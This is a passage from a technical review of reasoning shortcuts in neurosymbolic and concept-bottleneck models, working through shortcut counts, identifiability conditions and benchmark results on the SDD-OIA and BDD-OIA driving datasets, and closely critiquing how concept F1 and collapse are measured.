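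In 100 of the 208 joint shortcuts, the learned rule is the true one up to renaming, but the concepts are wrong. In the other 108, the rule is wrong too. For example, the extractor can switch on its first unit whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the rule can be "stop if the first unit is on". The extractor then computes the whole decision, and the inference layer passes it on unchanged.

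When the training data are incomplete, a model can also learn the correct concepts but the wrong rule. If no training scene has both a pedestrian and a red light, the rule "stop if exactly one of them is present" fits the labels as well as the true rule. A model that learns this rule drives on when both are present, even though it has detected them correctly.

A larger count does not necessarily mean a smaller share of correct solutions. For the stop rule, the share is the same whether the rule is given (1 of 27 maps is correct) or learned (8 of 216 pairs are correct). The 216 pairs also include near-duplicates, because the action that the rule assigns to "both" makes no difference if the extractor never outputs "both". Counting near-duplicates once leaves 108 solutions, of which 100 are joint shortcuts.

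The digit-parity task from the first section shows the same effect on a larger scale. Reducing each digit to 0 or 1 fits the labels even with complete data and a known rule. Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts for the digits 0 to 4 when the rule is given and about 100,000 joint shortcuts when it is learned. However, a direct calculation gives 64 for the digits 0 to 3, counting the identity, and 360 for 0 to 4.

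About nine-tenths of the joint shortcuts come from extractors that reduce every digit to one of two symbols. The learned rule then uses only 4 of the 16 entries in its table, and there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to fill the other 12. When Bortolotti and colleagues treat rules that differ only in unused entries as the same, the total falls to about 127.

### When labels are enough

The identifiability theorem in the 2025 paper states when correct labels guarantee correct concepts. A model has the intended semantics if all of the following hold:

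- The data satisfy invertibility and determinism.
- The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is zero.
- The model fits the true distribution of images and labels as well as any model could.
- The inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality.

Extremality is needed because the count covers only deterministic maps, while a real extractor outputs probabilities. Suppose the extractor divides its probability between two concept combinations to which the inference layer gives different labels. Extremality requires the layer's highest label probability to then be lower than the highest one it gives for either combination alone, so dividing the probability never improves the fit.

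DeepProbLog satisfies this condition. For example, it turns an even split between "neither" and "red light only" into a probability of 0.5 each for "go" and "stop". A layer with a sharp cut-off can violate the condition by turning a mixed value into a certain "stop", as in the leakage example where the "red light" value of 0.30 revealed a pedestrian. The 2025 paper requires only that the label probability be "no larger", but in the 2026 overview Marconato and colleagues require it to be strictly smaller. The strict version is right because a layer that is certain about every input would pass the weaker test.

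The strictest condition is that no wrong concept assignment fits the labels. When the rules are given and the training data are complete, this condition is met if every concept combination has its own label. That is not enough when the rules are learned. Suppose the labels identify all four combinations of pedestrian and red light. The extractor must then keep the four apart, but it can encode them in any of 4! = 24 ways, and a suitable rule exists for each. Only 8 of these encodings have the intended semantics. In one of the other 16, the first unit means "pedestrian" and the second means "exactly one of the two is present". The predicted labels are still always right, but the second unit does not correspond to any single concept.

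Restricting the extractor can remove wrong concept assignments that fit the labels. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, adding two digits has no joint shortcuts if the same network processes each digit separately. In a two-concept XOR task with a known rule, Marconato and colleagues find 15 shortcuts for an unrestricted extractor but only one for a network that processes each digit in the same way. The remaining shortcut swaps 0 and 1.

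It can be hard to show that a task has no shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats finding shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for assignments that meet a list of conditions, and proves that deciding whether a task has none is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once someone has found it, but no known method can quickly rule them out in every case. Counting them is #P-complete, which is generally considered harder still. These are worst-case results, and small tasks such as the stop rule remain easy.

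### Learning from limited data

The identifiability theorem assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues also summarises research in statistical learning theory on how large the concept error can be when a model has a small label error or is trained on a limited number of examples.

Yang and colleagues (2024) define the complexity of a rule set as the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. In the stop case, "go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the complexity is 2 if both labels are equally common. The maximum is 3, one less than the number of combinations, at which every label identifies the concepts completely. Below the maximum, there is always an extractor with zero label loss and infinite concept loss. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true concepts, so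 it is infinite when a shortcut gives them a probability of zero.

The emergency label raises the complexity, but not to the maximum. If a quarter of the scenes contain a pedestrian, the complexity is 2.75, so the negative result still applies even though only 4 maps fit the labels instead of 27. He and Li (2025) provide a more informative result, showing that the concept error remaining after unlimited data depends on how much the possible solutions differ. Here the solutions differ only on red lights in scenes with a pedestrian, so the remaining error is confined to those scenes.

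Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that, for inputs made of k separate parts all processed by the same extractor, a small label error guarantees a small concept error under certain conditions. The main condition is that when all parts share the same concept value, different values always give different labels. The sum of two digits meets this condition, because two zeros give 0 and two ones give 2. XOR does not, because both pairs give 0, and a model that swaps zeros and ones makes no label errors.

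The guarantee weakens as the number of parts, k, grows. The bound on the concept error is proportional to the k-th root of the label error, so with two parts a label error of 1% allows a concept error on the order of 10%. The number of examples that guarantees a given concept error also grows steeply. With two parts, cutting the permitted error to a tenth takes at least a hundred times as many examples.

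In driving, this result would apply to a car with two cameras and one obstacle detector that processes both images, if the rule is to stop when either image contains an obstacle. The condition holds because two clear images mean "go" and two images with obstacles mean "stop". The result does not cover recognising pedestrians and red lights in a single frame, because they are different concepts and the frame does not come in separate parts. According to Marconato and colleagues, extending the bound to less restricted extractors is an open problem.

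### Which solution training finds

None of these results predicts which of the possible solutions a network will learn. For the stop rule, 26 of the 27 maps are shortcuts, but that does not make a shortcut 96% likely, because training does not pick a map at random. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model can learn the intended concepts even when shortcuts exist. The counts also don't depend on what objects look like. Confusing a car with a cyclist counts the same as confusing a car with a stop sign, although one confusion may be much easier for a network to learn than the other.

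Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler functions when several fit the data, influences which concepts a model learns. For the stop rule, it would favour a single "reason to stop" unit over separate units for pedestrians and red lights, since telling them apart doesn't help predict the labels. Bortolotti and colleagues found signs of this bias in the digit-parity task. They measured concept collapse, the share of possible concept values that a model never uses. Two models that learned the rule had a collapse of 0.80, so they used only two of the ten digit values, as expected if they only distinguished odd from even. Even DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, had an average collapse of 0.36.

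Simplicity bias does not explain every failure. Another model in the same experiment had almost no collapse, yet its concepts were still poor. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that its more flexible inference layer explains the difference. In the rsbench paper, they trained three kinds of model on the XOR of four digits, each 0 or 1, with a separate network for each digit. All three recovered only about half of the digits, which they interpret as a sign that the models favoured neither the true map nor the shortcut. This is compatible with simplicity bias, because a network that swaps 0 and 1 is no more complicated than one that reads them correctly.

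Training can also make a model confident about a concept when the labels provide no evidence for it. If the labels fit several concept combinations equally well, a model should ideally give them equal probability. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) notes that a model which treats its concepts as independent instead commits to one combination arbitrarily.

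The stop rule shows why, although it may force the model to commit on only one concept. Suppose a scene contains only a pedestrian, and the model gives "pedestrian" the probability p and "red light" the probability r. The probability of "go" is (1 − p)(1 − r), and a perfect fit requires it to be zero, so p or r must equal 1. A model that sets both to 0.5 gives "go" a probability of 0.25, and training penalises it. The penalty disappears once either value reaches 1, even if that value is r and the scene has no red light.

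## Controlled experiments on rendered traffic scenes

The shortcut counts give the number of wrong concept assignments that would fit the labels, but finding out which concepts a network learns in practice requires training one. In the 2024 rsbench paper, Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on SDD-OIA and compared the models' concepts with the true ones.

### How to score the concepts

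The most detailed measure is the concept confusion matrix, which has a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each predicted one. The matrix below is for 100 hypothetical scenes of each type and the extractor from the first section, which outputs "red light only" whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light.

| True combination | Predicted: neither | Predicted: red light only | Predicted: pedestrian only | Predicted: both |
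|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect extractor would have entries only on the diagonal. Here the last two columns are empty because the extractor never outputs "pedestrian".

Concept collapse summarises the empty columns as 1 − p/m, where m is the number of combinations in the matrix and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. The extractor above uses 2 of 4 combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. With three concepts there are 8 combinations, and a model that uses only 2 has a collapse of 0.75. Collapse reveals merged concepts but no other errors. For example, an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all 4 combinations, so its collapse is 0.

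Twenty-one concepts have over two million possible combinations, so Bortolotti and colleagues count only those that occur in the test set or in the model's predictions. As a result, random errors can make collapse look low. Suppose the 1,464 test scenes contain 400 different combinations, and a model predicts a different combination for every scene, none of which occurs in the test set. Then p is 1,464, m is 1,864 and collapse is only 0.21, although every prediction is wrong.

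The other measure is the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. If 10 scenes contain a pedestrian and a model detects one in 10 scenes, of which 6 are correct, its F1 is 12 / (12 + 4 + 4) = 0.6. Macro F1 is the average of several F1 scores, so a rare concept counts as much as a frequent one. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some researchers use the name for a different formula, and that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5. For SDD-OIA, Bortolotti and colleagues state that they compute a separate F1 for each of the 21 concepts and four actions and then average.

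### Five models on the same scenes

Two of the five models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, have the traffic rules built in. The third is a CBM with a learned linear inference layer. The fourth is a plain neural network that maps the image directly to the four actions. For the fifth, Bortolotti and colleagues ran each image through CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, and trained a small network to predict the actions from the resulting 512 numbers.

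Four of the models received only action labels. The CBM also received concept labels for about 700 examples, roughly a tenth of the training set. These labels covered nine of the 21 concepts: all six reasons to stop and the green lights for going forward, left and right. Bortolotti and colleagues chose the training settings by their F1 on the validation set, then trained each model with ten random seeds for up to 40 passes through the data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs.

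| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Label F1 under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.09 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| CBM | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
| Plain network | 0.93 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.28 | 0.47 ± 0.19 |
| CLIP features | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

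These scores are for models from 2024 or earlier. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the CBM all extract concepts with ResNet-18, a small image network pretrained on photographs.

The plain network's label F1 had a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, these figures suggest that nine runs were almost perfect and one outlier scored about 0.4.

The two rule-based models have high collapse, as expected if they merge concepts. Under the traffic rules, a scene can require forward, stop or neither, combined with left, right, both or neither, which makes at most 12 labels. A model could therefore get every label right with only 12 concept combinations.

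Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the task induced reasoning shortcuts in all the models, but the label scores make this less certain for the rule-based ones. A reasoning shortcut by definition fits the training labels perfectly, so it should give a label F1 close to 1 on similar test scenes. DeepProbLog reached only 0.80, so some of its concept errors lead to wrong actions. These may be ordinary recognition errors or overfitting. Training scores would help to tell the two apart, but the paper gives only test scores.

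### How far the concepts are above chance

Guessing can score almost as high as a concept F1 of 0.49, but the exact score depends on how F1 is defined. The appendix to the rsbench paper describes the score for each concept as a "binary F1", which normally covers only the detection of true cases. The main text calls the measure "macro F1", which for a true-or-false concept could also mean the average of the F1 for "true" and the F1 for "false". The table shows what three ways of guessing would score under each definition.

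| Guess | Concept true in 10% of scenes: F1 for "true" | Same concept: average of both F1 scores | Concept true in 25% of scenes: F1 for "true" | Same concept: average of both F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Always "true" | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Coin toss | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

One result in the appendix suggests that the published scores average the F1 for true cases and the F1 for false cases. In one measurement of the plain network, the concept predictions had an accuracy of 0.74, an F1 of 0.42 and a collapse of 0.99, meaning that they were nearly the same for every scene. If the prediction is always "false" and is correct 74% of the time, the average is 0.74 / 1.74 = 0.43, close to the published value. If the score covered only true cases, constant predictions could reach 0.42 only if about half of the 21 concepts were true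 in most scenes. That is possible but less likely, since many of the concepts exclude one another.

On this reading, always answering "false" or tossing a coin scores between 0.40 and 0.47. The plain network (0.44), the CLIP model (0.43) and Logic Tensor Networks (0.46) all fall within this chance range, and DeepProbLog (0.49) is at most a few hundredths above it. If the score covers only true cases, the models compare slightly better with chance. For concepts that are true in a quarter of scenes, always answering "true" then scores 0.40, 0.09 below DeepProbLog. Only the CBM (0.61) is clearly above chance on both readings.

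Individual concepts can score well above or below chance even when the average is near chance. For example, a model could recognise "clear" almost perfectly and get other concepts systematically wrong. Checking whether the models confuse pedestrians with red lights would require scores or confusion matrices for individual concepts, but the paper gives only the average for SDD-OIA.

### Why the CBM has better concepts and worse labels

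The CBM has the highest concept F1 and the lowest label F1. Its lead on concepts probably comes from the nine concepts with labels. For illustration, if the other twelve were at a chance level of 0.45, the nine would need an average F1 of about 0.82 to give the overall average of 0.61. That average could therefore combine nine concepts that the model predicts fairly well with twelve that it has not learned.

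Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low label F1 to the linear inference layer, which they consider too simple for the rules. However, a linear layer can represent all four traffic rules exactly if the concept values are 0 or 1. For "forward", it can use this condition:

green light + follow + clear − 3 × (number of reasons to stop) > 0.5

If there is no reason to stop, one reason to go is enough to bring the sum above 0.5. A single reason to stop subtracts 3, which cancels all three reasons to go. With a green light, a clear road and a pedestrian, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so "forward" is false. The rules for "left" and "right" have the same form, with three reasons for and three against. "Stop" is true if any one of its six reasons is present.

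The training is therefore a more likely cause than the form of the inference layer. DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of 0.80 with the same type of extractor and no concept labels, so the extractor can support better decisions. The CBM also had to learn the rules from the action labels, and its training penalised concept errors twice as heavily as action errors. Its results varied considerably between runs, which suggests training did not reliably find a good solution. Training the inference layer on the true concepts alone would test this explanation directly.

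### Why TCAV may miss concepts

The plain network and the CLIP model have no concept layer, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted their concepts with TCAV. They counted a concept as present if moving the activations slightly in the concept's direction raised the model's output. This measures whether the output is sensitive to the concept, not whether the concept is in the image. If strengthening "pedestrian" always makes a network more likely to stop, the method counts a pedestrian as present even when the road is empty.

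At the last hidden layer, this problem arises because the network computes the output for each action from a weighted sum of that layer's activations, using the same weights for every image. Moving the activations in a given direction therefore either raises an action's output for all images or lowers it for all of them, so the method would give the same answer for that action in every scene. This may be why the predictions with a collapse of 0.99, which came from that layer, were almost constant.

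The other measurements also suggest that the method recovers very little. Bortolotti and colleagues applied it to eight layers of the plain network and found an average concept accuracy between 0.46 and 0.50 at every layer, which is about chance. Concept F1 stayed between 0.43 and 0.45, while collapse rose from 0.19 at the first layer to 0.43 at the last. They are inconsistent about how TCAV affects collapse, suggesting in the main text that its noise lowers the measured value but warning in the appendix that it can make collapse look too high.

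Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV may underestimate what a network has learned. A concept may be present in the activations even if no linear boundary separates it, and the sign of the output's response can be misleading even when such a boundary exists. A simpler test would be to check whether the linear classifier that gives TCAV its direction recognises the concept in new images. Until someone runs this test, the scores of 0.44 and 0.43 are weak evidence that the two networks lack the concepts.

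### Does the emergency test measure shortcuts?

All five models did worse on the 1,000 scenes with the emergency rule. Label F1 fell by 0.18 for DeepProbLog, 0.10 for Logic Tensor Networks, 0.15 for the CBM, 0.46 for the plain network and 0.09 for the CLIP model. On their conference poster, Bortolotti and colleagues describe the rule for a simplified version of the task, in which the car should go in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. Confusing pedestrians with red lights therefore lowers a model's score.

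If concept errors were the main cause of the drops, models with worse concepts should have larger drops. The plain network and the CLIP model have almost the same concept F1, yet the plain network has the largest drop and the CLIP model the smallest. TCAV may be inaccurate for both models, but the comparison still doesn't support using the drop to measure concept quality.

The CBM, the plain network and the CLIP model also have no written rules to replace, and the paper does not explain how Bortolotti and colleagues tested them under the new rule. Perhaps they ran these models unchanged and compared the predictions with the new labels. In that case, even a model with perfect concepts would score lower, because it would still stop at red lights in an emergency.

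The CLIP model's score of 0.81 would then show that a model can ignore the new rule and still get most labels right. The plain network did slightly better than the CLIP model on ordinary scenes, so the rule alone should not have reduced its score to 0.47. The rest of the drop probably comes from the images. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) uses the same dataset and describes the 1,000 scenes as containing combinations of actions absent from the training set. The plain network may perform poorly on such scenes because it was trained on only 6,820 rendered images. It is the only one of the five models for which Bortolotti and colleagues mention no pretraining.

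The drop therefore combines at least three effects: wrong concepts, an outdated rule and unfamiliar scenes. Replacing the outdated rule in the two rule-based models removes its effect, which makes their drops easier to interpret. Scoring the same 1,000 scenes under the original rule would show how much of each drop comes from the scenes themselves.

### Digits and geometric patterns

Bortolotti and colleagues ran the same five models on two simpler tasks. In MNAdd-EvenOdd, a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum, but the training pairs cover only some combinations of two even digits or two odd digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports 49 possible shortcuts for this task. In Kand-Logic, a model sees three pictures, each with three coloured shapes, and decides whether all three pictures follow the same pattern, such as "all shapes have different colours". The concepts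 are each object's shape and colour.

| Model | Digits: label F1 | Digits: concept F1 | Digits: collapse | Patterns: label F1 | Patterns: concept F1 | Patterns: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| CBM | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
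| CLIP features | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

DeepProbLog's result on the digits is much clearer evidence of a shortcut than its result on traffic scenes. Random guessing among ten equally common digits gives a concept F1 of about 0.10. DeepProbLog scored 0.06, yet its sums were almost always right. Its collapse of 0.61 means it used only about four of the ten digits on average, even though Bortolotti and colleagues had added a training term that rewards using more of the digits.

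On the patterns, guessing among three shapes or three colours scores about 0.33. Logic Tensor Networks, the plain network and the CLIP model all scored close to this with little or no collapse, so zero collapse does not show that a model has learned good concepts. The CLIP model predicted the labels almost perfectly while its concept scores stayed at chance, although TCAV may again have failed to detect what it learned.

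The CBM again benefits from concept labels. For the digits, it had 100 labelled examples, covering only 3, 4, 8 and 9. Its concept F1 of 0.44 is roughly what a model would score if it recognised those four digits perfectly and the other six hardly at all. For the patterns, it had only 20 labelled examples and scored the lowest label F1 of the five models. The linear layer plausibly explains this low score, because no weighted sum of individual colours can determine whether two objects have the same colour.

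### Vision-language models on SDD-OIA

On the traffic scenes, Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language model, a newer kind of model that takes an image and a written question and answers in text. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is openly available and has 7 billion parameters, and compared several ways of applying the traffic rules. In their own method, VLC, the vision-language model names the concepts and a logical circuit applies the rules to them exactly.

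Before any training on the task, the model's concept accuracy was 0%. After training on the concept labels, it was 37.33% on ordinary test scenes and 31.92% on the OOD scenes. These percentages appear to count a scene only if all 21 concepts are right, because Chen and colleagues treat concept accuracy as a lower limit for the accuracy of the actions. If errors on different concepts were independent, both scores after training would correspond to about 95% accuracy per concept. Under the same assumption, a model that gets each concept right 70% of the time would get all 21 right in fewer than one scene in a thousand, so the model could still have recognised some concepts when it scored 0%.

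Action accuracy also counts a scene as correct only if all four actions are right. With the trained vision-language model, VLC had the highest action accuracy on both sets of scenes. It must have reached at least 37% and 32%, because correct concepts always lead to correct actions. Chen and colleagues also tested Prism, in which a language model applies the rules to the concepts that an untrained vision-language model names. Prism got all the actions right in 15.64% of ordinary scenes and 17.08% of OOD scenes. Always guessing the same combination of actions would be right in about 8% to 13% of scenes if the possible combinations were equally common.

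A vision-language model trained directly on the actions did substantially worse on the OOD scenes than on ordinary ones, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it may have learned wrong or incomplete rules. They found the same problem in a simpler task, computing the XOR of several binary digits. After training on images with three digits, the model was right 99.83% of the time on new images with three digits but only 46.55% with five, slightly worse than guessing, even though the rule was the same.

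VLC learned its concepts from concept labels, so these results do not replace the 2024 experiment. They show that a model can learn most of the 21 concepts when people supply the correct values, but not which concepts it would learn from action labels alone. The improvement over the CBM may come from the better model or from more concept labels.

VLC also needs someone to supply the rules in logical form. Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter language model to translate a written description of the traffic rules into formulas. The formulas were all valid, but they agreed with the true rules for only 50.70% of the possible inputs. Larger vision-language models might recognise the concepts better. On the digit and pattern tasks, increasing the model's size from 3 to 32 billion parameters raised concept accuracy by 13 to 58 percentage points.

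## Evidence from real driving images and a real vehicle

Testing whether a model learns the intended concepts from real traffic requires real images rather than rendered scenes. BDD-OIA provides annotated dashcam frames for this test, but a model can score badly on them simply because the concepts are hard to see or the annotations are poor. Scores from models trained with concept labels for every frame indicate roughly how much is learnable.

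### Training with all the concept labels

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) compares an ordinary CBM with an extended version, CBM-AUC, on BDD-OIA. The ordinary CBM uses only the 21 concepts that people have named, while CBM-AUC adds nine unlabelled concepts meant to capture knowledge that drivers use but do not put into words. Both models take as input image features from Faster R-CNN, an object detector fine-tuned on BDD100K.

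CBM-AUC computes the score for an action as θ₁(x)c₁(x) + … + θ₃₀(x)c₃₀(x), where c₁ to c₃₀ are the concept values for image x and θ₁ to θ₃₀ are their weights. A separate part of the network computes the weights from the image, so they differ from frame to frame. Training penalises weights that change abruptly when the concepts change slightly. It also rewards unlabelled concepts for keeping enough information to be matched with the image they came from.

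Sawada and Nakamura also trained a model that has only unlabelled concepts. The table gives F1 scores on the test frames.

| Model | Forward | Stop | Left and right, average | All four actions | 21 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.457 | 0.610 | 0.292 |
| Unlabelled concepts only | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.098 |
| CBM-AUC | 0.803 | 0.751 | 0.538 | 0.658 | 0.342 |

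The concept scores are low even for the two models that had labels. If the scores measure only how well a model detects true cases, as is usual, a model that always answered "true" would score about 0.20, judging by the published number of frames per concept. The model without concept labels scored half that, yet it predicted "stop" almost as well as the ordinary CBM. So on real frames too, a model can make fairly good decisions without learning the named concepts.

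The nine extra concepts improved the predicted actions, mostly the turns, but they make the explanation less complete. Maps of the pixels that influence one unlabelled concept highlighted a traffic sign, traffic signals and the cars ahead. Someone who reads only the 21 named concepts misses this part of the decision. The changing weights can also hide part of the decision, because a concept could have the value 1 in every frame while its weight alone determines the action. The penalty on abrupt changes discourages this but does not rule it out.

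Sawada and Nakamura compared CBM-AUC with an earlier model by Xu and colleagues, which predicted actions better (F1 of 0.718 against 0.658) but concepts worse (F1 of 0.208 against 0.342). The earlier model predicts actions and explanations side by side from the same features, so its actions do not depend on its explanations. Sawada and Nakamura caution that this difference in design makes the scores hard to compare directly.

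### Training without the concept labels

Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested what DeepProbLog learns from BDD-OIA when it is given the traffic rules and action labels but no concept labels. They chose DeepProbLog because it guarantees that predictions obey the rules. Besides the rules for the four actions, they required the concepts to be consistent with one another, so that the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle.

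The extractor was a small network that turned 2,048 image features into 21 concept probabilities. Marconato and colleagues obtained the features from Faster R-CNN and a layer that Sawada and Nakamura had trained. If the concept labels helped train that layer, even the runs "without concept labels" benefited from them indirectly, which would make poor concepts in these runs even more surprising.

They compared six set-ups, each over ten runs:

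| Set-up | Concept labels | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM-AUC | yes | 0.708 ± 0.001 | 0.621 ± 0.001 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels alone, then the rules | yes | 0.648 ± 0.002 | 0.603 ± 0.001 |
| DeepProbLog | no | 0.714 ± 0.001 | 0.394 ± 0.062 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | no | 0.721 ± 0.001 | 0.481 ± 0.003 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | yes | 0.682 ± 0.002 | 0.605 ± 0.001 |
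| DeepProbLog with both | yes | 0.683 ± 0.003 | 0.617 ± 0.001 |

The entropy term penalises a model that gives a concept the same value in nearly every frame. The penalty is zero only when the model predicts each concept as true half the time. This target is wrong for BDD-OIA, where the most frequent concept applies to only 34% of frames, but the penalty still counteracts collapse.

DeepProbLog predicted the actions better without concept labels than with them, but its concept F1 was 0.21 lower. The fair comparison for that score is about 0.60, which the same kind of extractor reached with full supervision, rather than a perfect score of 1.

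Marconato and colleagues also compared true and predicted concept combinations on the training frames. For some actions, DeepProbLog trained without concept labels predicted the same combination whatever the true one was. Because the model had trained on these frames, this cannot be a failure to generalise to new images. With concept labels, the predictions were much closer to the true combinations, except for left turns.

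Marconato and colleagues use the example of mistaking pedestrians for red lights to illustrate the danger, but their BDD-OIA results do not show that DeepProbLog made this mistake. The results are averages over all 21 concepts and matrices of whole combinations of concepts. The matrices show that the model stopped distinguishing the different reasons for an action, but scores for each concept would be needed to tell which concept labels it gave those reasons.

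### How bad the concepts are

The original paper reports a concept score of 0.342 for CBM-AUC, while the later comparison reports 0.621. The most likely explanation is that Marconato and colleagues averaged the F1 for true cases and the F1 for false cases, as Bortolotti and colleagues seem to have done for SDD-OIA. If the F1 for true cases is 0.342, an F1 of 0.90 for false cases gives an average of 0.621. An F1 of 0.90 is plausible because most concepts are false in most frames, and always answering "false" would score 0.93 on the false cases.

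On this reading, always answering "false" gives a concept F1 of about 0.47. DeepProbLog scores lower, at 0.394, and adding the entropy term only raises its score to about that level. If 0.394 instead covered only true cases, DeepProbLog would have learned better concepts without labels than CBM-AUC did with them in the original paper.

A model can score below constant guessing on a rare concept if it uses that concept as a general reason to stop. Suppose a concept applies to 163 frames, but the extractor turns it on in all 10,432 frames labelled "stop", including those 163. Its averaged F1 for this concept is then 0.37, compared with 0.50 if it never predicted the concept, even though the action is right in all 10,432 frames.

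The standard deviation of 0.062 supports the same conclusion. It is at least twenty times as large as in any other set-up, although the action F1 hardly varied. One would expect this if different runs learned different wrong concepts that fit the actions equally well.

DeepProbLog treats the concepts as independent, so it cannot split probability between such solutions. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a diffusion model that can, because it fills in the concept values over several steps and later values can depend on earlier ones. For a frame labelled "stop", it can give "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian" a probability of one half each.

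Concept F1 scores the predicted values after rounding, so a model that assigns similar probabilities to a red light and a pedestrian may do no better than one that is confidently wrong. To see the benefit of expressing this uncertainty on real frames, researchers also have to measure calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right.

### When the annotators disagree with the rules

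Left turns remained a problem even with concept labels. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the annotations, which often mark a left turn as possible without marking any of the concepts that would justify it. The published counts fit this explanation. Annotators marked left as possible in about 5,900 frames, but marked the three reasons for going left in at most 1,404 frames in total. Unless the misaligned names in that table distort the comparison, about three quarters of the "left" frames have no recorded reason.

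An extractor that learned the annotations perfectly would therefore get the action wrong in those frames. This helps to explain why the extractor trained on concept labels alone had the lowest action F1 of the six set-ups. DeepProbLog's action F1 also fell, from 0.714 to 0.682, when it was given concept labels, and part of that drop comes from the mismatch between concept annotations and action labels in the data.

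It is also harder to say on BDD-OIA whether DeepProbLog's errors are reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. An action F1 well below 1 was a reason for doubt on SDD-OIA, but on BDD-OIA even the best extractor could not fit all the labels under the rules, and nobody knows how close it could get. Applying the rules to the annotated concepts and scoring the resulting actions would give part of the answer.

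Sawada and Nakamura describe two frames that no set of rules can reconcile. The only annotated concept in both is a car as an obstacle, but one frame is labelled "stop" and the other "stop, left, right". They write that one can hardly tell from the second image whether a turn is possible, and suggest that video might help. In another frame, their model predicted that there was no lane on the left. They found this reasonable, but it counted as a false alarm because the annotators had not marked it.

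Errors like these affect rare concepts most. The test set probably contains only about 30 examples of the rarest concept, so ten missing annotations could change its F1 considerably.

A low concept score on real frames can also be due to features that miss small objects in a busy street, rather than to the rules. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced Faster R-CNN with Inception-v3, a general image classifier, and kept the same concept labels, CBM-AUC's concept F1 fell from 0.342 to 0.16 and its action F1 from 0.658 to 0.485.

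### No exact count and no emergency test

The 2023 paper does contain a shortcut count for BDD-OIA. Marconato and colleagues divide the concepts into three groups, one for forward and stop and one for each turn, and apply the formula Mᴹ to every set of M combinations with the same label:

| Label | Combinations that give it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| neither forward nor stop | 1 | 1¹ |
| forward | 7 | 7⁷ |
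| stop | 280 | 280²⁸⁰ |
| left possible | 7 | 7⁷ |
| left not possible | 57 | 57⁵⁷ |
| right possible | 7 | 7⁷ |
| right not possible | 57 | 57⁵⁷ |

The product has 904 digits. Only 280 combinations are possible for "stop", fewer than the traffic rules alone would allow, because the program that produced the count also enforces consistency between concepts.

This number describes the rules more than the dataset. The calculation assumes that every allowed combination occurs in training, but the training frames can cover at most 0.8% of the possible combinations of 21 concepts. It also ignores contradictory labels, even though a single contradictory pair like the two frames with a car would reduce the count to zero.

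BDD-OIA also has no counterpart to the emergency scenes in SDD-OIA. Researchers could apply the emergency rule to the annotated concepts, but the resulting labels would be unreliable. Annotators marked reasons for an action, so someone who had ticked "red light", which is enough reason to stop, may not have ticked "person" too. The emergency rule would then label the frame "go" even though a pedestrian was on the road.

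A split by concept combination is more feasible. For example, researchers could hold out all frames with both a red light and a pedestrian for testing. However, they can only use combinations that annotators recorded often enough, and they cannot generate more scenes for the rare ones.

### Driving models whose concepts nobody has checked

Despite its faults, BDD-OIA has a human label for each concept in each frame. Some driving models use concepts that have no labels to check them against. For example, *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff et al., 2023) uses short descriptions of traffic scenarios written by the language model GPT-3.5. Its model scores how well each description matches an image and predicts control commands, such as steering, from these scores.

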